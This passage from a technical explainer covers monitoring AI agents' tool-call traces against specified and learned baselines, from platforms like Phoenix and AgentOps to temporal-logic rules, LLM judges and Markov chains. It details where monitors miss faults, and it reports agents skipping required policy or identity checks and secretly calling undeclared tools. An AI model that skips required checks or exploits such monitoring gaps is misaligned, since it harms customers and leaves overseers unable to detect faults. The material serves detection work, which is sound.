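Zhu and Pu also tested the models on pairs of identical traces with different origins, for which the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When these traces still contained plenty of other detail, Claude Opus 5 wrongly named an origin in 12.5 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 87.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max always named one. Instructing the models to rule out other origins before answering reduced the rates for the first three to 0, 13.9 and 38.9 per cent but made no difference to the other two. With these instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer more often when the evidence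 was sufficient, in 34.0 per cent of such cases instead of 24.3. A model's confident explanation of a failed run is therefore weak evidence that the trace contained the cause.

### What a partial record does to a baseline

Suppose the policy tool had never produced spans. The shop's 100 past runs would then appear as 70 runs of L R M and 30 of L M. The new run, which actually skipped the policy check, would match the most common sequence, so a learned baseline would not flag it. The written rule that every R needs a P before it would flag all 70 good refunds, so staff would probably switch it off.

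A run with no recorded deviation may have been only partly recorded. The shop can check for this by comparing its traces with records that the agent doesn't produce, such as the payment provider's list of refunds or the policy database's access log. If the access log shows a query that no trace contains, the shop should mark the affected runs as "not fully observed" and keep them out of the baseline until it fixes the tracing.

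## What do Arize Phoenix, AgentOps and similar platforms do?

Observability platforms such as Arize Phoenix and AgentOps collect and store the traces of an agent's runs, and let people search and score them. The refund shop could use either one to view the run L R M, in which the agent paid a customer without checking the policy. Finding that run among thousands is harder, because the shop usually has to specify what a bad run looks like first.

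### AgentOps the product and AgentOps the practice

"AgentOps" is the name of both a product and a field of work. Dong, Lu and Zhu used it for the field in a 2024 paper that goes by two titles. *AgentTrace* (2026) cites the paper as *AgentOps: Enabling Observability of LLM Agents*, and *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) cites it as a taxonomy of AgentOps. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* also lists the product's website in its references, so readers need to check which AgentOps a citation refers to.

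Later surveys gave the practice a wider scope. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims to be the first to propose the concept systematically, and divides the work into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis (finding where a failure began) and resolution. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) keeps these four phases and describes the 2024 paper as mainly about tracing. It calls the AgentOps product "AgentOpsMonitor", which distinguishes it from the practice.

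The 2026 survey also tests how much the phases add, using 96 runs of simulated services, some of which process orders and refunds. Wang and colleagues planted a fault, such as choosing the wrong order or skipping the policy check, in 72 of the runs. Some of the damage was permanent, so a run passed only if it ended in the right state without any unsafe action.

With no intervention, 25 per cent of runs passed, which is the share that had no planted fault. Repairing runs after they failed a final check produced the right end state in 99 per cent of cases, but only 50 per cent passed. When a language model also watched the runs and interrupted suspicious ones, 85.4 per cent passed. It caught all 72 faulty runs and stopped none of the 24 clean ones. The planted faults were probably easy to recognise, so this perfect score is a poor guide to how well detection would work in practice. The benefit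 of interrupting a run early is more likely to carry over to real use. If the refund shop scores its traces overnight, it can find L R M, but the agent will already have paid the customer.

### Phoenix

Arize describes Phoenix as an open-source platform that teams host themselves, with no paid tier. Arize released version 22.0.1 on 21 November 2026. Arize's *Release notes* (2026) show five new major versions since mid-June, some of which changed features that a baseline might depend on. For example, version 22 removed fields beginning with "cumulative" from the span and trace filters, so a saved search that used one would need rewriting.

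An application sends its spans to Phoenix, usually with OpenInference's attribute names. Phoenix stores them in a database, and staff can browse each run as a tree or filter the runs. Since August 2026, a filter can combine conditions on several spans of the same trace. The shop should be able to search for traces that contain a refund but no policy check, which would find L R M. This search would miss L R P M, where the agent checks the policy only after the refund, unless it also compared the times of the two calls. An AI agent connected to Phoenix can also query the data in SQL, a standard database language.

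Phoenix also supports testing before release. A dataset is a collection of test examples, an experiment runs the agent on them, and an evaluator scores the results. The shop could put 50 old refund requests into a dataset, run the current agent and a new version on each, and compare the scores. Developers can write these experiments as ordinary software tests, which can block a release if the scores are too low.

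Phoenix lets users tag an experiment as a "baseline". This seems to mean a set of test results for later comparison. It is not a model of how the agent behaves with real customers.

An evaluator can be code or a language model acting as a judge. In May 2026, Arize added code evaluators that run on the Phoenix server, for use on experiments. Ready-made evaluators check for leaked personal data, claims that the conversation doesn't support, and signs of a frustrated user. Arize also lists a guide to setting up Phoenix so that a language model continuously scores traces from live traffic.

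Phoenix can chart scores, delays, costs and error rates over time, but someone has to look at the charts to notice a change. The release notes from mid-June to late November 2026 list no new monitors or alerts. According to the notes, version 21 requires a login by default when other computers can reach the server. Shops with an older installation should check whether theirs requires a login, because refund traces can contain customers' addresses.

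### What Arize AX adds

Arize recommends AX, its commercial platform, for teams that need continuous production workflows, and lists alerts among its functions. In a comparison table that Arize had published by June 2025, Phoenix gets only partial marks for dashboards and alerts, while AX gets full marks. Both have continuous scoring. Arize's *On premise releases* (2026) mentions webhooks for AX's alerts, so they can also reach other systems. If the shop wants a message when a score drops, it can pay for AX or add its own alerting to Phoenix.

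AX also has a feature called Signal, which Arize says surfaces recurring issues in production traces. Arize's introduction doesn't explain whether Signal compares an agent with its own past behaviour. Even if it works as described, a search for recurring issues could easily miss L R M, which has happened only once.

### AgentOps

AgentOps groups an agent's activity into sessions. After a developer adds two lines of code, the software finds the installed libraries for calling language models and records their calls, according to AgentOps. Developers can mark other functions to record them as nested spans. AgentOps also uses OpenTelemetry.

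AgentOps' *Dashboard* describes a list of past sessions with their total running times, a chat-style view of the model calls, and charts of the types of events and how long they took. Users can label sessions with tags such as "production". According to AgentOps' *Core Concepts*, the software also records the operating system and the versions of Python and AgentOps, so a team can check whether a change from the agent's baseline behaviour coincided with a software update.

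AgentOps's features include cost tracking, replay and infinite-loop detection, according to AG2, an agent framework that works with it. AG2 describes replay as watching the execution step by step, so replaying a refund should show the recorded payment without making a second one. AgentOps publishes the application under the MIT licence, and teams can host it themselves. These descriptions date from April to August 2026, so teams should check them against the latest release.

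Errors, timing and cost would not reveal the problem with L R M. All three tool calls succeeded, and the run was probably a little faster and cheaper than usual because it skipped a call. Wang and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that reschedules medical appointments. The patient asks to keep the old appointment until a new one is confirmed, but the agent cancels it first and then finds no free slot, and every tool call can still return successfully.

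Loop detection has a small built-in expectation that a healthy agent doesn't repeat itself forever, but it wouldn't flag L R M, which contains no loop.

### Arize's trajectory evaluation, step by step

Arize's *Agent Trajectory Evaluations* documents a way to score the whole sequence of tool calls in AX, and the page was still available in November 2026. The procedure has six steps:

1. Export the spans. The example takes those from the past seven days.
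2. Keep the model calls from the relevant traces.
3. Extract the tool calls that the model requested, with their arguments, and put them in order so that each trace becomes one row.
4. Give an LLM judge the ordered calls, the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. The team can add a reference trajectory, which is an example of the expected sequence.
5. Ask the judge to label the trajectory "correct" or "incorrect" and to explain the label.
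6. Attach the result to the root span, which is the top span of the trace, so that staff can filter for incorrect runs.

For the faulty refund, the judge would see requests to look up order 7731, refund £40 and send a message. Arize's sample instructions define a good trajectory as one that progresses logically, uses the right tools and takes no unnecessary detours. They can't include this shop's refund policy, and the faulty run (L R M) has fewer steps than a correct refund, so a judge could reasonably label it "correct". To prevent this, the shop has to add the rule that a policy check comes before a refund, or supply L P R M as a reference and decide how closely a run must match it.

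Another weakness is that the third step collects the calls the model requested, whether or not they ran. Arize's *AI agent tracing and evaluation* warns that requesting a tool and running it are different events. If the shop's software had blocked the payment, R would still appear in the row.

Arize's *Trace-level Evaluation*, a similar guide for Phoenix, avoids this by building the sequence from the tool spans. Its example is a film recommendation agent that should select films before it reviews or summarises them. Three judges each read a different part of the trace:

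| Constructed case | Does the answer fit the request? | Are the tool calls sensible? | Do the tool results support the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Reviews films before selecting any | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Cites a rating that no tool returned | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |

The tool-call judge can catch calls made in the wrong order because its instructions state the right order. These instructions are a specified baseline written in ordinary language. Three constructed cases show that the method can work, but they don't give an error rate, so the shop would need to test the judge on its own labelled runs.

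The guide also turns off tracing while the judges run, because their model calls would otherwise be recorded in the same project as the agent's. A team that forgot this step could include the judges' calls in its baseline for the agent.

Both procedures judge one run at a time, so they can't detect a change in how often a sequence occurs. If refunds that begin with the policy check (P L R M) rose from 10 to 50 per cent of runs, the judge could rightly label every one of them "correct", but the shop might still want to know why the agent had changed.

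Arize's tracing guide recommends comparing a failed run with a successful one for a similar request, including the order of tools, their arguments and the number of steps. But this advice is for someone who already has a failed run to investigate. The guide also advises them to start by writing down what a healthy run should contain. In its refund example, the agent retrieves the policy before deciding whether the customer is eligible.

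### Checking traces without a judge

Some faults are plain enough for ordinary code to find. The program tracelint applies fixed rules to a trace. Ashwin, its maker, says it flags tool errors the agent ignored, calls whose arguments don't fit the tool's definition, and loops. He gives the example of an agent that tries to charge a card, receives an error, and tells the customer that the order has shipped. A judge that reads only the final message may find nothing wrong.

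Arize has published an article on using tracelint with Phoenix's spans. Tracelint can fail an automated software check, so developers could run the agent on test requests before each release and stop the release if tracelint finds a fault. Fixed rules give the same result every time and can identify the span that broke them. However, L R M has no tool error, invalid argument or loop, so the checks Ashwin lists would not flag it.

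In Phoenix, the shop could write a few lines of code to check that every refund span follows a policy-check span in the same trace. Code suits a rule this exact better than an LLM judge, which might misread the sequence. A judge is more useful when the question needs interpretation, such as whether the customer's complaint is a valid reason for a refund.

### How the platforms compare

Published comparisons mostly cover what the platforms record. A table in *Agent System Operations* sorts tools by the metrics, logs and traces they support. Wang and colleagues conclude that current tools are still largely designed for monitoring and may not support anomaly detection well enough.

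Wong and Chen compared several platforms in September 2026, including Phoenix, AgentOps, LangSmith, Langfuse and Weights & Biases Weave. They found no documented way for any of these five to record operating-system activity independently of the application. A team can send such records to a platform as custom spans but must collect them itself.

The table below combines these comparisons with the companies' own documentation. It includes CloudWatch, Amazon's general monitoring service, because it works differently from the others.

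| Platform | Records | Compares with a specified expectation | Learns a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Nested spans | Yes, with judges, code or tests | None announced from June to November 2026 |
| Arize AX | Nested spans | Yes, and can send alerts | Unclear for Signal |
| AgentOps | Sessions and nested spans | Detects loops, according to AG2 | None among the features AG2 lists |
| Langfuse | Typed steps and a graph of the agent | Supports evaluation | Not covered by the comparisons |
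| LangSmith | Nested runs | Supports evaluation | Not covered by the comparisons |
| Weave | Nested operations | Supports evaluation | Not covered by the comparisons |
| CloudWatch | Metrics over time | Yes, with fixed thresholds | Yes, for individual metrics |

A product with a gap in the last column may still have the function, because Wong and Chen were studying operating-system evidence and had no reason to ask about learned baselines. A buyer should ask each vendor whether the product learns an agent's usual sequences of tool calls and, if so, from which runs.

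Vendors' comparisons of their rivals also need checking against recent releases. In June 2026, for example, Langfuse described Phoenix's evaluators as code that users run themselves, although Phoenix had been able to run code evaluators on its server since May. The same page's claim that Langfuse's MIT licence is more permissive than Phoenix's Elastic License 2.0 is easier to verify.

### What AWS recommends and what a team still has to build

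AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* calls for a continually updated baseline for each agent and automatic detection of drift and anomalies, which is more than most of these platforms provide. AWS recommends detecting these with CloudWatch anomaly detection, which estimates a metric's expected range from past values and flags values outside it. AWS suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and windows of a month or longer for stable ones.

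The shop could send CloudWatch the percentage of refunds that followed a policy check. If this fell from 100 to 80 in one day, CloudWatch should flag it. But the shop has to think of the rule first and calculate the percentage from its traces. CloudWatch would learn the normal range of that percentage, but not that L P R M is a usual sequence and L R M is not.

If a team never updates a baseline, legitimate changes will cause false alarms, as AWS warns. AWS says gradual drift will also go unnoticed, but that is more of a danger when the baseline does move. Suppose the refund agent skips the policy check in 1 per cent of refunds in the first week, 2 per cent in the second, and so on. If the shop compares each week only with the one before, the difference is always one percentage point, even in week 20, when the agent skips a fifth of the checks. A comparison with the original 100 runs would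 show a rise from 0 to 20 per cent. The shop should therefore keep a fixed baseline from a period it has reviewed, as well as a rolling one.

To flag L R M as a new sequence without a rule about refunds, the shop would have to add several parts to Phoenix or AgentOps:

- a daily job that turns the tool spans of each run into one ordered sequence;
- a count of how often each sequence occurred in past runs, kept separately for each agent and restarted or reviewed when developers change its model, instructions or tools;
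- a rule for how rare a sequence must be before staff look at it;
- a way to keep confirmed bad runs out of the count, so that repeated faults don't become normal;
- an alert that reaches someone who can stop the agent, with a link to the trace.

The first two parts are short programs for an agent with four tools. Upkeep will probably take more work, because someone has to review the flagged runs and record which ones were faults.

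The shop also needs enough history. According to Langfuse, AX's Pro plan keeps traces for 30 days. That is enough for a monthly baseline, but to compare this December with last December, the shop would have to export its sequences and store them elsewhere.

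## How is expected behaviour written down in advance and checked?

The simplest specified baseline is a single reference trajectory, such as L P R M for a customer entitled to a refund. A program can compare a run with this reference in four common ways:

- Strict matching requires the same calls in the same order.
- Unordered matching requires the same calls in any order.
- Subset matching requires every call in the run to be in the reference, so the agent may leave calls out but not add any.
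- Superset matching requires every call in the reference to be in the run, so the agent may add calls but not leave any out.

The program can also measure how much the agent's tool calls overlap with those in the reference. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models and agents, calculates precision as the number of matching calls divided by the number the agent made, and recall as the number of matching calls divided by the number in the reference. Here, precision and recall count tool calls within one run, not flagged runs.

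| Run | Strict | Unordered | Subset | Superset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L P R M, usual refund | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| P L R M, policy first | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| L P M, refusal | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| L R M, no policy check | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| L R P M, check after paying | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4/4 | 4/4 |
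| L P R R M, pays twice | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 4/5 | 4/4 |

L R M passes only subset matching. All three of its calls are in the reference, so precision is perfect, but one of the four reference calls is missing. Subset matching therefore detects extra actions, such as the second payment in the last row, but misses omitted ones, while superset matching does the reverse.

No mode separates the three good runs at the top from the three bad runs below. Strict matching rejects every bad run, but it also rejects two good ones, the refusal and the refund that starts with the policy check. The other modes don't distinguish L P M from L R M, or P L R M from L R P M.

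If the shop listed L P R M, P L R M and L P M as alternative references, strict matching would accept all 100 past runs and reject the three bad ones. *AuditKIT* supports such lists and scores a run against the reference that fits it best, which it describes as an optimistic measure. For example, a run in which the agent wrongly refuses a refund matches L P M perfectly.

How arguments are compared matters as much as the order of the calls. *AuditKIT* can require identical arguments, require only those in the reference, or ignore arguments. If the shop ignores them, a £400 refund on a £40 order passes. If it requires identical arguments for every call, a message to the customer fails when the agent words it differently from the reference. A sensible compromise would be to compare the refund (R) exactly and the message (M) only by name.

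Default settings can also let a bad run pass. By default, Traceloop's *Execute agent-tool-trajectory evaluator* compares arguments, ignores order and sets the pass mark at 0.5. If the score were recall, L R M would score 0.75 and pass.

### Rules about a trace

A rule constrains one part of a run and leaves the rest open, so the shop doesn't need to list every acceptable sequence. These rules would cover most of what it cares about:

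| Type of rule | Rule for the refund agent | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Required order | Every R has a P somewhere before it | L R M |
| Forbidden tools | The agent calls only L, P, R and M | Deleting a customer's account |
| Number of calls | At most one R per order | L P R R M |
| Limit on arguments | No refund exceeds £200 | R with £400 |
| Data from an earlier step | R's order number appears in an earlier result of L | A refund on an order the agent never looked up |

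The first rule says that for every position i where the call is R, there is an earlier position j where the call is P:

∀i (cᵢ = R ⇒ ∃j < i: cⱼ = P)

All 100 past runs satisfy this rule. L R M and L R P M both break it, although unordered matching accepted L R P M.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, provide a language for rules like these. It comes from linear temporal logic, a formal way to describe the order of events. They build on conformance checking, in which analysts compare the recorded steps of a business process with a model of the permitted sequences. (Such a model can also come from past runs.)

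One of their sample formulas is G(search → F cite), which means every search must eventually lead to a citation. A developer who copied this form by writing G(R → F P) would require a policy check after each refund. That rule would reject all 70 of the shop's past refunds and accept L R P M, where the refund comes before the check. The correct version is ¬R W P, which means "no refund until a policy check, or no refund at all".

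Their language can also refer to the data in a call. Suppose a customer asks about two orders, and the agent checks the policy for one but refunds both. This satisfies the simple rule, because a policy check (P) comes before each refund (R). To catch the error, the shop would need a stricter rule that a refund of any order x must follow a policy check for x.

A program can check some rules before the agent acts. Suppose a rule requires a certain step before any refund. When the agent requests a refund, the program can check whether that step has happened and block the payment if it hasn't. It can't do the same for "every refund is followed by a message", because the message could still come at any time until the run ends.

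Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and calculate a compliance score, which is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If the five rules in the table have equal weights, L R M scores 0.8 because it breaks one of them. That is a high score for an unauthorised payment, so the shop should treat a few rules as pass or fail.

The researchers tested seven models on 12 types of workflow with artificial arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4 per cent of runs but passed only 15.3 per cent of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some of those failures may be harmless, because the rules came from one correct trace per task and an agent could fail for making calls in parallel. When a program blocked each violation with a warning but let the agent repeat the call, compliance improved for five of the seven models. Under a stricter version that ended the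 run after repeated violations, three models complied less than in either of the other two settings.

Elkoussy and Perez generated their rules automatically from the correct traces, but they expect experts in the field to write them in deployment. They didn't study how often those experts would get a rule wrong.

### AgentPex: rules from the agent's own instructions

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) try to save some of this work in *Willful Disobedience*. An agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, already contains many rules. Their program, AgentPex, extracts these rules with a language model and uses other model calls to check each trace against them.

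AgentPex first converts the trace into a standard format with the system prompt, the tool definitions and the messages. It then extracts four kinds of general rule:

- what the agent may say and how, such as "give no subjective comments";
- the order in which the agent must do things;
- pairs of tool calls that must never follow one another;
- the arguments each tool accepts.

The extracting model may use only rules that the text states explicitly. For an airline agent, it found 68 rules of the first kind and 36 of the second. AgentPex also predicts a plan and a final state for each task.

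LLM judges then score the trace from 0 to 100 on each set of expectations, plus one for whether the arguments came from the conversation. The overall score S combines these scores Sᵢ with weights wᵢ of 3, 2 or 1:

S = min(lowest critical score, Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

The minimum prevents good scores on other tests from hiding a failure on a critical one. The tests of what the agent said and whether it followed the plan are always critical, but the test of required order is not. In one example, an airline agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings. AgentPex found that the agent had used four subjective or overly polite phrases, sent four messages together with a tool call, and not checked that the cancellations had worked. The overall score was 85, the same as the score for what the agent said, so the polite phrases may have limited it more than the missing check did.

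Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, all older models. In τ²-bench, a run passes or fails based on the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer.

Of 58 Claude runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83 per cent) broke at least one rule. This figure probably overstates the danger, because 449 of the 723 violations across all 140 Claude runs were messages sent together with a tool call, which often makes no difference to the customer. The seven cases in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check, the same kind of fault as L R M, are more worrying.

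AgentPex predicted task failure only weakly. Its score for what the agent said had an AUROC of 0.680, and a threshold of 65 caught 48 per cent of the failed runs. This is partly because a run can break a rule and still succeed, or follow every rule and still fail.

The evidence that AgentPex applies its rules correctly is thin. Human annotators reviewed 15 of its assessments from the telephone tasks and agreed with all 13 that reported a violation. Even if a fifth of all such reports were wrong, a sample of 13 would contain no mistakes about one time in 20. The other two assessments reported no violation, which is too few to estimate how many violations AgentPex misses. In a separate sample of ten extracted rules, nine were fully supported by the prompt and one lacked a condition. In another sample of ten passages from the prompts, AgentPex had captured nine. Sharma and colleagues scored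 each trace only once, so they don't know how much the scores would vary if they repeated the scoring.

Checking a trace took an average of 139 seconds and cost about $0.019. The shop could check 10,000 runs for about $190, but each check takes too long to run before every payment. AgentPex should flag L R M if the agent's instructions include a rule to check the policy before refunding. If the shop never wrote that rule down, AgentPex cannot extract it, though its predicted plan might still include the check.

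### AgentTrust: testing what an agent claims to do

AgentTrust starts from a shorter document, the capability contract, which is an agent's public description of its skills. Other agents use it to decide where to send work. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes how AgentTrust tests such a contract, using a weather agent as an example.

AgentTrust writes three types of test request, called probes. An in-scope probe is a request for something the agent offers, such as the current weather in Paris. An out-of-scope probe is a request for something it doesn't offer, such as scheduling a meeting. A near-miss probe is a request that sounds relevant but isn't, such as a question about how much snow fell in Boston last winter. An LLM judge scores each reply from 0 to 1, and AgentTrust looks up which tools the agent called.

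AgentTrust combines a specified baseline with a learned one, which consists of the tools the agent calls during in-scope probes. If the agent normally calls a weather service but answers one question about Tokyo from memory, AgentTrust flags the missing call. An LLM judge also checks whether every tool in the learned baseline fits a skill in the contract.

The trace can override the judge's score:

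| What the trace shows | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No violation | The judge's score stands |
| A declared tool used for an out-of-scope request | Halved |
| An answer from memory where the agent should have called a tool | Zero for that probe |
| A tool that fits no declared skill | Zero for the agent's whole trust score |

The last row covers an agent that secretly calls a tool it never declared, then politely refuses the request. A judge that read only the reply would give it a high score.

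AgentTrust probably wouldn't catch L R M, because all three tools fit a contract that offers refunds. The documented checks cover undeclared tools and the absence of any tool calls, but not a single missing step. The shop would also have to run the probes with a dummy payment system, since an in-scope probe could trigger a real refund.

Red Hat reports no detection or false positive rates. It says the method covers only single exchanges and has trouble with agents that have dozens of tools, because the probes may never trigger the rarely used ones. It also says the judge and the agent may share the same weaknesses.

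### What if several trajectories are correct?

The main objection to specified baselines is that an agent can often do a task correctly in several ways, and nobody can list every way to do it badly. *EnvFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, gives the example of independent read-only calls, which can be made in any order. Five such calls have 120 possible orders.

A partial order solves this part of the problem by specifying the order of some calls and leaving the others free. Apple's *TrajectoryExpectation* lets developers write one directly, along with a list of forbidden tools. For the refund agent, the order would be "L and P in any order, then R, then M". This accepts both of the shop's refund sequences and rejects L R M and L R P M. Refusals would need a second specification that forbids R.

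The developer must also decide whether to allow extra calls. L P R R M can pass despite its second payment if the shop allows them, but a harmless repeated lookup fails if it doesn't. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that work with images and text, gives credit for a corrected call even if an earlier attempt was wrong. That is reasonable for a search, but a refund to the wrong customer is still a problem after the agent pays the right one.

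Another approach is to specify the outcome and let the agent choose its route. The shop could require that every payment in its database belongs to an eligible order. This rule accepts any sensible sequence, but it catches L R M only if the customer wasn't entitled to the money. Otherwise the database looks the same as after a correct run, and the missing check goes unnoticed until the agent pays a customer who isn't entitled to the money.

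In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5 reached the right outcome in 79 per cent of runs on simulated shop tasks, but only 58 per cent also passed a check of the procedure. For a Mistral model, the figures were 68 and 16 per cent. An LLM judge assessed the procedure, and a manual check of 150 of its assessments found 89.3 per cent accurate.

Outcome rules can be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of four well-known benchmarks with those of human experts on 496 tasks. The benchmarks and the experts disagreed on 92 tasks, or 18.5 per cent. In one case, a customer cancelled two flights and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark listed $1,628 as the correct answer, which included the cancelled flights. In another, an agent passed without processing two returns because the benchmark's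 rule required the database to stay unchanged.

Vaghasiya and colleagues then built their own benchmark, which checks outcomes with fixed rules and uses an LLM judge only for matters such as the quality of a reply. The judge's verdict can't reverse a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases and were too strict in the other 19. This agreement is promising, but two of the four researchers work for the company CoreThink AI, and the team tested its own design on different tasks from those in the audit.

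Partial orders and outcome rules make a specification more flexible, but they don't make it complete. An LLM judge might detect a fault that no rule covers.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

LLM judges given clear criteria can agree closely with people. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 steps on four scales, using written descriptions of each level. Its agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.851, compared with 0.874 among the experts. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges given a list of subgoals for each task reached 0.84 to 0.92, though the study counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

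Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). The correction was large when Elkoussy and Perez compared an LLM judge with a fixed rule that every name or number in an answer must appear in a tool's result. The two agreed on 77.6 per cent of answers. But the rule accepted only 20.9 per cent of answers and the judge 6.4 per cent, so they would have agreed on about 75.4 per cent by chance, and kappa was only 0.09. The low kappa doesn't necessarily mean the judge was wrong, because it also had to decide whether the results supported each claim.

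LLM judges do worse when they have to find errors without specific criteria. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked human annotators to review 1,131 errors that judges had reported in customer-service and coding runs. The annotators fully agreed with 49 per cent of the reports. In another 26 per cent, the judge had found the right step but explained the error badly, and the remaining 25 per cent were false alarms. The share of false alarms from one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 41 per cent at low reasoning effort to 16 per cent at high effort. The judges saw only the steps up to the one they were assessing, as they would when monitoring a live run.

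*Counsel* measures how often a reported error is real, but not how many errors the judges missed. *Claw-Eval* (2026) has some evidence on missed errors. A judge based on Gemini 3 Flash read the full transcripts, including every tool call, and had the grading program's source code. It still missed 12 of 27 safety violations that the program had found by checking the arguments of tool calls. Giving the judge the full audit logs as well added two false alarms and caught none of the 12 it had missed.

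A judge's verdict can also change from one evaluation to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one benchmark 23 times with the same agent and settings, and the success rate ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent. Some of the variation came from the agent, but the judge also wrote new grading criteria each time. Fixed criteria would remove that source of variation.

A judge and a benchmark sometimes disagree about whether a run succeeded. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes runs in which the agent did what the customer asked and passed the benchmark, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rejected the run. In two of the three examples, the agent had broken the policy by sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn, a violation that AgentPex also found often. The judge was applying the policy as written. If the shop doesn't want to review every run with a trivial breach, it has to specify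 in the judge's instructions which rules are serious enough to fail a run.

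## How is a baseline learned from the order of past actions?

The simplest learned baseline is a list of the complete sequences of actions an agent has produced. It works for the refund shop because 100 runs contain only three sequences, but other agents vary far more. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, which tries to fix reported software problems. Even with commands grouped into broad types such as "search" and "edit", the runs followed 1,730 different sequences. A rule that flagged every new sequence would flag most of this agent's good runs.

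Researchers therefore learn from shorter pieces of a run, as Forrest and colleagues did with system calls. The smallest useful piece is a pair of consecutive steps.

### A graph of which call follows which

A directly-follows graph has a node for each tool and an arrow from one tool to another if the second ever came straight after the first. The shop's 100 past runs give these counts:

| From | To L | To P | To R | To M |
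|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| L (look up order) | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| P (check policy) | 10 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| R (refund) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

All 100 runs end after M, the message to the customer.

A program can flag any run that uses an arrow with a count of zero. This catches L P R R M, which pays twice, because no past run went from R to R. It also catches L R P M, which checks the policy only after paying. But it accepts L R M, the refund with no policy check, because both of that run's arrows have counts above zero. The arrow from L to R comes from the ten runs of P L R M, where the agent checked the policy before it looked up the order. The graph doesn't record what happened before the current call, so the program can't distinguish those ten runs from one with no check. For the same reason, it accepts P R M, a refund on an order the agent never looked up.

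### From counts to probabilities

A first-order Markov chain turns the counts into probabilities. It divides each count by its row's total and multiplies the results along the run:

P(c₁, …, cₙ) = P(c₁ | start) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(cₙ | cₙ₋₁)

| Run | Share of past runs | Probability in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| L P R M | 60% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.486 |
| L P M | 30% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 |
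| P L R M | 10% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001 |
| L R M | 0% | 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 |

The chain makes the bad run, L R M, 90 times as probable as P L R M, a good sequence that the agent has produced ten times. In the past runs, whenever the agent started with P, it went on to L and then R. The chain counts this one unusual choice three times, because it treats the start, the step from P to L and the step from L to R as separate rare events. L R M has the usual start and only one rare step. Any threshold that flags L R M will therefore also flag P L R M, which is one ordinary run in ten.

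A second-order chain solves the problem here by predicting the next call from the last two. When a run started with L, the next call was P in all 90 cases, so L R M gets a probability of zero. After P and then L, the next call was always R, so P L R M gets 0.1, which is its actual share of the runs.

Longer contexts need more data. An agent with 40 tools has 1,600 possible pairs of calls, and many of them will be too rare to estimate well. A context of two calls may also be too short. If the agent checks the policy, looks up two orders and then pays, the policy check is outside the window when it pays. The written rule "every R has a P somewhere before it" applies however many calls come between the two.

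### Does an unusual order predict failure?

Cho and colleagues tested this kind of graph on 12 public datasets of agent runs. They labelled every message and tool call, then merged all points in the runs that had the same latest label. This produced a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with permitted steps between them. They then dropped any step that occurred only once, unless it was the only way out of its state. The machines had 7 to 43 states and took at most about a tenth of a second to build. Their predictions of the next step were almost identical to those of a first-order Markov chain, so the machines should have the same weaknesses.

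On the datasets Cho and colleagues tested, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 per cent of real sequences whose steps had been shuffled. They were worst at detecting a missing step, as in the run L R M. When the researchers deleted one step from a run, the machines rejected between 61 and 98 per cent of the altered runs, depending on the dataset.

Whether a run kept to familiar links said almost nothing about whether it succeeded. The share of steps that a machine could replay had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance. A more informative measure was how improbable the steps were on average:

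CE = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ)

Here T is the number of steps, aₜ is the step taken and qₜ is the state the machine was in. Using the shop's counts, L P R M scores 0.26 bits, L R M scores 1.16 and P L R M scores 2.49. Averaging removes the penalty for longer runs, but the good variant still looks more suspicious than the bad run.

Cho and colleagues combined such scores with other measures for each state, including message length and error rate, and trained a classifier on runs already labelled as successes or failures. Its AUROC was 0.799 on SWE-agent and 0.941 on a set of telephone customer-service tasks. The order of steps explains only part of this performance. In a separate comparison on SWE-agent, a simple model that used the measures for each state had an AUROC of 0.813, while the same kind of model had 0.793 using only plain statistics of the sequence, such as its length and how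 often each step and pair of steps occurred.

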